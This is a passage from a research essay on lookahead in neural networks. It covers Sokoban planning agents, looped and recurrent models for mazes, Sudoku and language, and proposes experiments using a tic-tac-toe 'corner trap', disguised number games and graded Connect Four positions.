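To test whether the agent followed the plan, the group built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's state so that the plan avoided the short route and started along the long one. When they altered the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Changes of the same size in random directions produced these results in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, though the 27.8% figure varied widely between runs.

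*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the weights build such a plan. Certain numbers in each square's state stand for a direction, and a high value means a box on that square will go that way. One set of weights extends routes one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the route, so the values for the last steps of a blocked route weaken and another route can replace it. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

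They checked this account by erasing what the network had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 groups of numbers that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 groups cut it by 10.5%. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

This mechanism resembles what O needs in the corner trap, because it carries a problem later in the line back to the first step and weakens that step. But a wall in Sokoban is already on the board, and the game has no opponent. In the corner trap, the network has to work out that X will reply on 7.

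### Whether the agents search

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, confirmed that the agent follows an internal plan. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also asked whether the agent searches, meaning that it forms several plans, estimates the outcome of each and chooses the best. They found no sign of a stored value for each plan, and waiting did not help most on the levels where a standard search program had to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent refines one plan using rules of thumb.

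This is compatible with Bush and colleagues' description of the same kind of agent as searching in parallel from both ends. An agent can extend several pieces of a route at once and drop the blocked ones without comparing the outcomes of two complete plans. If search means comparing lines of play, suppressing weaker routes is a limited form of it.

The same study found a more modest reason why waiting helps. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. Six waiting steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly from that level. The agent had also learned to delay on its own. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty, and its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers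 made it wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

### More loops than in training

A network that has learned a step it can repeat should solve harder problems than it trained on when it runs for more loops. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) with convolutional networks, which, like the Sokoban agents, update each square from its neighbours.

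In one task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After training on 32-digit strings, looped networks (which reuse their layers) and unlooped networks of equal depth got at most about 35% of 40-digit strings right. With extra loops, the looped networks got more than 90% right, while unlooped networks with 68 layers still failed. A looped network trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 loops solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and over 70% with five more loops.

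Running too long can also hurt performance, which researchers call overthinking. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) aims to prevent this and reports that networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved mazes as large as 201 × 201 with high success. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the training method. The network first runs for some loops that don't count towards the weight changes, then for more loops that do. This teaches it to improve whatever state it is in rather than to finish at a particular loop. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a later study by Knutson and colleagues that disputes such results and argues that networks of this kind don't learn correct algorithms.

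Both maze studies also included chess puzzles, the closest this line of work comes to a game tree. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 with higher ratings. The network had to mark the squares where the correct move starts and ends. They report that extra loops helped here too.

That is encouraging, but a puzzle's rating measures how often people fail to solve it, not how many plies it requires. In the study of image and video models described earlier, Stockfish's shallowest setting solved about three quarters of the puzzles. Extra loops might have helped the network find attacked pieces and open lines more reliably without helping it look further ahead.

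### Two small models for Sudoku and mazes

In 2025, two very small recurrent networks did well on puzzles that defeat large language models. The company Sapient Intelligence released the first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. One of its two modules updates its state at every step, and the other updates only after the first has taken several steps. Together they revise the whole answer over as many as 16 rounds, and training corrects it after each round. Trained on about 1,000 examples per task, the model solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

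Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then showed that a simpler design works better. Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million parameters and uses a single two-layer network, which repeatedly updates a working state and a draft answer. With attention, it solved 85.3% of the mazes and 74.7% of the Sudokus. A version that mixes information between squares with fixed weights instead of attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes.

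ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, found little evidence that the hierarchy the first model is named after matters. Replacing the model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size hardly changed the score on those puzzles. Repeatedly revising the answer did matter, and more during training than at test time. This counts against the simplest form of the recurrence view, in which a network does better because it computes for longer on the problem in front of it. Part of the benefit came from what the network learned from the rounds of revision during training, which it could then use in fewer rounds.

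Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on both the Sudoku and the maze sets, but they had no special training on these puzzles, while the small networks had trained on nothing else. Language models can also do much more than solve one type of puzzle, so this comparison is weak evidence of which design is better at lookahead.

Sudoku also suits repeated revision better than tic-tac-toe does. A wrong Sudoku draft usually contains a visible error, such as two 7s in one row, which the next round can correct. A bad tic-tac-toe move contains no such error, so in the corner trap, O on square 3 looks fine until X replies. A loop that revises a draft until nothing in it clashes would accept the corner. To reject it, the loop would have to generate X's reply, and training on Sudoku doesn't teach a network to do that.

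### Accuracy and loops in language models

Geiping and colleagues found that more loops improved their model's scores on reasoning tests. Scores levelled off early on questions that need little reasoning but kept rising for longer on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, as one would expect if the loops do useful step-by-step work.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes this model as running with up to 50 loops. Since the average in training was about 32, that looks like a gain beyond the trained range, but it isn't. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops *r* in two stages:

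$$\tau\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\log 32-\tfrac12\sigma^2,\ \sigma\right),\qquad r\sim\text{Poisson}(e^{\tau})+1,\qquad \sigma=\tfrac12$$

This distribution has a long tail, and by this formula roughly one draw in seven gives 50 loops or more, so the model was often trained at that depth. The comparison to a model with 50 billion parameters refers only to the amount of computation. The looped block has about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 passes through it take about as much computation as one pass through a network with 48 billion. This doesn't mean that the model is as good as an ordinary one of that size.

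Other looped language models show gains that shrink or reverse:

- *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) loops a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. Simply repeating the layers became unstable as loops increased. With several changes to the design, the average over seven tests was highest at 12 loops, though the gains had begun to level off before that.
- *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares a small 12-layer model with a four-layer one that runs 1, 3, 6 or 12 times. On a test of grammar, six loops scored 69.4 and the 12-layer model 63.8, but the other loop counts scored between 62.3 and 64.5. On another task, the looped models were mostly weaker than the unlooped one.
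- *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in a whole text over several rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of loops. With the amount of training computation held equal, the best design looped only a few layers in the early middle of the network, and looping more layers made it worse.

Most of these tests measure grammar, common sense or school mathematics, so they provide little evidence about game trees. They do show that a network has to learn to use the extra depth a loop provides, and that a network with a badly placed or overlong loop can perform worse than an ordinary one that uses the same amount of computation.

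### Loops compared with writing

A chain of thought also lets a model use its layers many times, but it passes a token from one round to the next, while a looped model passes its internal state. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, and that a state of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can carry 40,960. A looped model could in principle keep several lines of play in its state at once, whereas a written analysis has to spell them out one after another. But 40,960 bits is an upper limit, and none of the results above shows a looped language model storing alternative moves in its state.

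According to *LoopCoder-v2*, each extra loop is another full pass through the block, so the time spent in the block grows in proportion to the number of loops. In the usual implementation, the memory that holds earlier tokens' states also grows in proportion. A chain of thought lengthens the text, but the model can write more of it on a hard move and none on an easy one. A looped model can adjust its computation to the move's difficulty only if its stopping rule works.

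An ordinary transformer that writes out its steps seems to be enough for small games. The top models in Rada and Lisý's tests rarely lost at tic-tac-toe, and Xu and colleagues' models solved much deeper path puzzles once they could write each step. The recurrence view can't explain why a model that is allowed to write still loses such a game. It also explains little about models that aren't allowed to write, because spotting the trap takes only a few sequential steps and current models already have enough layers for them.

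The case for looping is stronger in games such as Connect Four, where a single pass has too few steps and a long written analysis often fails to guide the move. Even there, a looped network would need training that rewards it for finding the opponent's best reply, as Leela's training did. The Sokoban agents learned to plan from reward alone, so such training doesn't necessarily need a search program as a teacher, but it does need a game in which the opponent punishes a player who doesn't look ahead.

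It may also become harder to tell which models use loops. Redwood Research points out that a transformer that runs 60 layers twice has about the same serial depth as an ordinary one with 120 layers, and a few more loops would take it well beyond that. Redwood also notes that the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model is much harder for people to follow than that of earlier models. The cause is unclear, but the public evidence would fit a change in architecture that added depth. If a commercial model does loop, its one-token answers no longer come from a small, fixed number of steps, and the no-CoT results for older models are a poor guide to how far it can look ahead.

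## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most comparisons between game-playing models change several things at once. A newer model usually has more chess in its training text, more computation and more practice at written reasoning than an older one. Even the three sets of chess positions that Pleiss and colleagues built differed in more than familiarity. An experiment can separate the explanations only if it changes a single factor and the explanations predict different results from that change.

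### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation for a lost easy game as if it were the only cause. "Architecture" means one forward pass is too short or too narrow to look ahead. "Learning" means some setting of the weights would let the model look ahead, but training produced a simpler method. "Data" means the model has seen too few games, and "elicitation" means the model can look ahead but the test doesn't reveal it.

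| Change | Architecture | Learning | Data | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More game data of the same kind | Gains on familiar positions only | Gains only where the simpler method works | Large gains, including on new positions | Little change |
| New notation for the same position | No change if the model can read it | Worse if the simpler method relies on the old notation | Worse if few records use it | Large change, for better or worse |
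| Chain of thought allowed | Large gain, because writing adds steps | Gain only if training taught the model to use what it writes | Small gain | Gain, perhaps matched by a better prompt |
| More layers or loops, trained on the same data | Correct play reaches more plies ahead | Little change | Little change | No change |
| Deeper positions | Sharp drop after a certain number of plies | Errors wherever the simpler method fails, even at shallow depths | Errors depend on how rare the position is | Similar error rate at every depth |

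Changing the notation is the easiest experiment, but it separates the explanations poorly because three of them allow a new notation to hurt performance. Adding layers isolates the effect of the architecture much better, but it requires retraining the model, which outsiders can't do with a commercial one. An experimenter can separate learning from data by keeping the number of training games fixed and changing the mix of games. If the model only needs more games, the mix should matter little.

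Several causes can also act together. For example, extra layers may help only once the model has enough training games, so the most useful experiments vary two factors and test every combination.

### The corner trap in numbers

The number game that Rada and Lisý used to disguise tic-tac-toe allows a test of the corner trap without the familiar board. The first player to hold three numbers from 1 to 9 that sum to 15 wins, and this magic square matches the numbers to the squares of the board:

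```
 2 | 7 | 6
---+---+---
 9 | 5 | 1
---+---+---
 4 | 3 | 8
```

*The Classification of Magic SET Squares* (2020) explains that the rows, columns and diagonals of the 3×3 magic square are the only sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that sum to 15.

In the corner trap, X holds 2 and 8, O holds 5, and it is O's turn. If O takes 6, O threatens to complete 5 + 6 + 4, so X must take 4. X can then win by taking either 3 (with 8 and 4) or 9 (with 2 and 4), and O can take only one of them. O loses in the same way by taking 4. If O takes 7 instead, X must take 3, which creates a single threat that O can stop. O can draw by taking 1, 3, 7 or 9.

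Four of O's six choices draw, so a model that guesses scores about 67%, and usually between 57% and 76% over 100 independent answers. A model that only counts X's open sets scores 0%, because it picks 4 or 6, the two choices that don't draw. Each of these spoils two of X's open sets, while every other choice spoils one. A score near zero is therefore more informative than a mediocre one, since it suggests a method that stops too early.

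The experimenter should give the model this position in three forms: as an ordinary board, as the number game, and as a list of the eight winning sets written in arbitrary labels, which the model can use without geometry or arithmetic. The model first answers with a single token. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Ordinary board | Numbers | Listed sets | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
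| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model knows the board pattern but does not calculate from the rules |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The arithmetic gets in the way |
| Right | Right | Right | The model calculates, or recognises the game and recalls the answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model has trouble reading the board |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Any of the four explanations could hold |

The experimenter then repeats all three forms and lets the model reason in writing. If the model fails every form when it must answer in a single token but passes every form after writing out its reasoning, it can apply the rules but did not take enough steps internally. That result fits both the architecture and the learning explanations. If the model still fails after writing, its text may show whether it missed X's reply or found the reply and ignored it.

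### What could spoil the number test

The added arithmetic is the most obvious confound. To spot a threat, the model has to add two numbers and subtract the result from 15, which may use up layers it could otherwise use to look ahead. *Tools for Mathematical Ludology* (2019) describes a version that uses the numbers from −4 to 4 and a target of 0. The trap then has X on −3 and 3 and O on 0, and the losing moves are −1 and 1. The sums are easier, but a minus sign may be its own token, which gives the network an extra pass before it outputs the digit.

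A one-ply question would also help. If X holds 2, 4 and 8, and O holds 5 and 6, which number wins for X? If a model can't answer 3 or 9 in a single token, its failure on the trap isn't evidence about its lookahead.

The drawing numbers in the original version are all odd and include 7, so a model that tends to answer 7 for unrelated reasons would score 100%. Adding 5 to every number fixes this, because the losing choices become 9 and 11 and the drawing ones 6, 8, 12 and 14. Multiplying every number by *a* and adding *b* gives many more versions, with a target of 15*a* + 3*b*.

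A model may also recognise the disguised game. In the tests by Rada and Lisý, which come closest to this design, seven of the nine models named tic-tac-toe in more than 80% of their reasoning summaries for the original number game. Two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and GLM-5.2, played better with numbers than on the ordinary board, making 100% optimal moves instead of about 95%. Rada and Lisý suggest that the models have probably seen the magic square before, since it is a well-known puzzle. Some models did much worse when the game was told as a story about a river, and Qwen's share of optimal moves fell to 72%.

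Rada and Lisý's study doesn't show what the models can do in one pass. The models wrote more when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote about 800 tokens per move on the ordinary board and about 1,750 when the numbers were 5 higher. Rada and Lisý also varied the reasoning effort of two smaller models, but only on the ordinary board, and GPT-5 mini still wrote about 350 tokens per move at the lowest setting tested. Their scores don't show how a model handles this trap, because they average over all the positions in which a mistake was possible.

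*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with and without reasoning. It tests Qwen3 on several tic-tac-toe variants with thinking mode on and off, using the same prompts. But the prompts allow step-by-step reasoning before the answer, so the model can still write out its analysis when thinking mode is off.

### Positions graded by depth

Tic-tac-toe is too small for a graded test of lookahead. Garrido Merchán's 4 × 5 version of Connect Four works better because a computer can solve every position in it.

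For each position, the experimenter runs minimax to one ply, then two, and so on, using the same simple evaluation at the end of every line. The position's grade is the shallowest depth at and beyond which minimax always picks a best move. The test should include only positions in which a list of local rules, such as "win, then block, then fork", picks a wrong move. Positions of every grade should have the same proportion of correct moves, so that guessing succeeds equally often at all depths.

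A model that looks three plies ahead should do well up to grade three and worse than chance at grade four, because the selection favors positions where a shallower search goes wrong. A model that relies on memory should show no such drop. If a better prompt raises the scores equally at every grade, poor elicitation probably caused some of the errors.

Existing studies cover parts of this design:

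- Mishra and colleagues scored wins, blocks and forks separately. In three of their four games, accuracy fell as the number of plies needed rose from one to three. In the cube game it was equally low for all three, which suggests trouble reading the board. None of the questions asks the player to avoid a fork, as the corner trap does.
- *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* grades chess puzzles by the search depth that Stockfish needs. Its two models found the first move in 90% to 92% of mates in one and 70% to 77% of mates in three, but across all the puzzles accuracy did not keep falling between depths 2 and 30. This is not what a fixed limit on plies predicts. However, the models generate images and video, not text, and an engine's depth doesn't show whether a familiar pattern would have been enough.
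- Garrido Merchán compares games by the length of the tactic that decides them. His exhaustively checked games jump from tactics of one or two moves to endgames that take up to 10 or 16, so they leave out the lengths in between. He also notes that no builder varied the opponent's search depth while keeping everything else the same.

A model can choose the right move without looking ahead correctly, so an experimenter should also grade the reply that the model expects. Mishra and colleagues give an example where a model chose the winning fork, but in its reasoning it expected the opponent to block one threat, missed the win on the other and predicted a draw.

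An easier experiment would be to put the local rules into the prompt. Rada and Lisý gave GPT-5 nano a memory of its past tic-tac-toe games, with comments on each move. Adding a short list of general rules drawn from those games raised its share of draws against a perfect opponent from 82.6% to 86.8%. They did not separately test positions where such rules fail. Garrido Merchán's 80 exceptions would be a good set to start with. A model that lacks only knowledge of the local rules should improve on ordinary positions but not on the exceptions, while one that can search should already do well on both.

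### Games newer than the model

A model can't remember a game invented after its training cutoff. The three new games that Mishra and colleagues designed met this condition in June 2025, but later models may have been trained on the paper. Experimenters should therefore generate new games for each test and keep them private until the test is over.

One easy way to do this, based on the number game, is to take nine random labels and choose eight sets of three at random as the winning sets. There are about 44 billion ways to choose the sets, which give at least 120,000 different games even if games that differ only in their labels count as one. Hardly any of them are equivalent to tic-tac-toe, so recognising the familiar game won't help the model. A computer can solve each game and find positions where a tempting move loses to a single reply.

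Errors in deep positions could come from mixing up names. In simulation tests by Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6 percentage points lower on five-move sequences when numbered terms such as "term1" replaced the names in the rules than when random strings did. Its loss from numbered terms also grew with the number of moves, from about 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten. An experimenter could check this explanation by giving the model a line of play and asking for the position at the end.

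*GENSTRAT* (2026) comes closest to testing models on new games at scale. It used results from 50 generated betting games to predict how strong each model would be on ten fresh ones, and fixed the predictions before any match. Across 440 matches, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.96. On ten card games without betting, it was 0.83. So the ranking of the models carries over to games they have never seen, but it doesn't show how many plies they look ahead.

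In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), language models judged how fair and how fun 121 grid games would be, but did not play them. Most of the games were new variants of tic-tac-toe. The study also includes computer players, which range from one that moves at random, to a rule-based imitation of a human novice, to one that searches about five plies ahead. A follow-up could have the language models play these games and compare their moves with the computer players' moves in positions where the computer players disagree. The computer player that best predicts a model's moves would roughly indicate how that model plays.

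### Training from scratch

To control what a model has seen, the experimenter has to train it. The corner trap allows a small test: train a transformer only on tic-tac-toe games that never pass through the trap or its rotated copy, then ask it for a move in that position. A network that had only memorized moves would have no stored move for that position. But it could still choose an edge, the correct move, because of a pattern it learned elsewhere, so a correct answer alone wouldn't prove that it searches.

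The larger version would use the 4 × 5 Connect Four board and vary the number of training games, the mix of depths in them, and the number of layers or loops. Training would exclude whole families of positions. If the architecture is the limit, the depth at which a network starts to fail should increase with its number of layers, regardless of the training data. If learning is the problem, that depth should change with the mix of training games. Garrido Merchán's small hand-built network plays this game perfectly, so a much larger trained network that fails is probably not failing because it is too small.

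Each setting needs many runs. When Frydenlund repeated a supposedly impossible path-finding experiment, 3 of 20 runs succeeded. At that rate, five runs would all fail about 44% of the time, and 20 runs would all fail about 4% of the time.

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment. Nagar and Tan controlled the tic-tac-toe positions but started from language models pretrained on a great deal of other text. Saparov and colleagues trained from scratch on balanced data, but on path-finding, which has no opponent. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) tests general language models such as OpenLLaMa 3B alongside chess-trained ones on 300 checkmate puzzles, but the models come from different projects, so they differ in more than the amount of chess in their training.

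### Finding the opponent's reply inside a language model

The remaining experiment would test whether the network represents X's reply before the model answers. In the Leela experiments, disturbing the network's representation of the player's own later move changed its choice, but the evidence about the opponent's reply was much weaker. The same tests on a language model should therefore use positions where a tempting move fails because of one reply that is hard to guess.

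A trial run could use two tic-tac-toe boards, both with O on 5. The corner trap has X on 1 and 9, and its twin has X on 1 and 6. If O plays 3, X must answer on 7 in both cases, but only in the trap does that answer create two threats. The experimenter would write out the board twice in each prompt, because a token can't use anything that comes after it, and square 7 has the whole board before it only in the second copy. They would then run the network on the trap and replace its internal state at square 7 of the second copy with the corresponding state from the twin. If O's move to 3 becomes more probable, the network had been using information about what X gains on 7.

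A stored rule that marks 7 as a square where X can fork would give the same result, so the full experiment needs a larger game, with a reply that neither blocks nor captures. The experimenter would test whether a probe can read this reply from the network before the first move appears, then use patching to test whether the choice of first move depends on the encoded reply. A copy of the network with random weights would be the control, as it was for Leela. The experimenter should check every layer, since late layers may override a correct calculation.

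The main difficulty is finding a model with public weights that plays well without writing anything before its move. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played decent chess, but outsiders can't examine its internal state. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a model that predicts a whole line of play, including the opponent's replies, so an experimenter would know what to look for. The paper reports how often these lines contain no mistakes, using 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 positions from human games. But those scores concern the moves the model writes, and the model might not work out the opponent's reply until it has written its own move. A probe at the last token before the first move could test this, though if it found nothing, the model might still hold the reply in a form the probe can't read.
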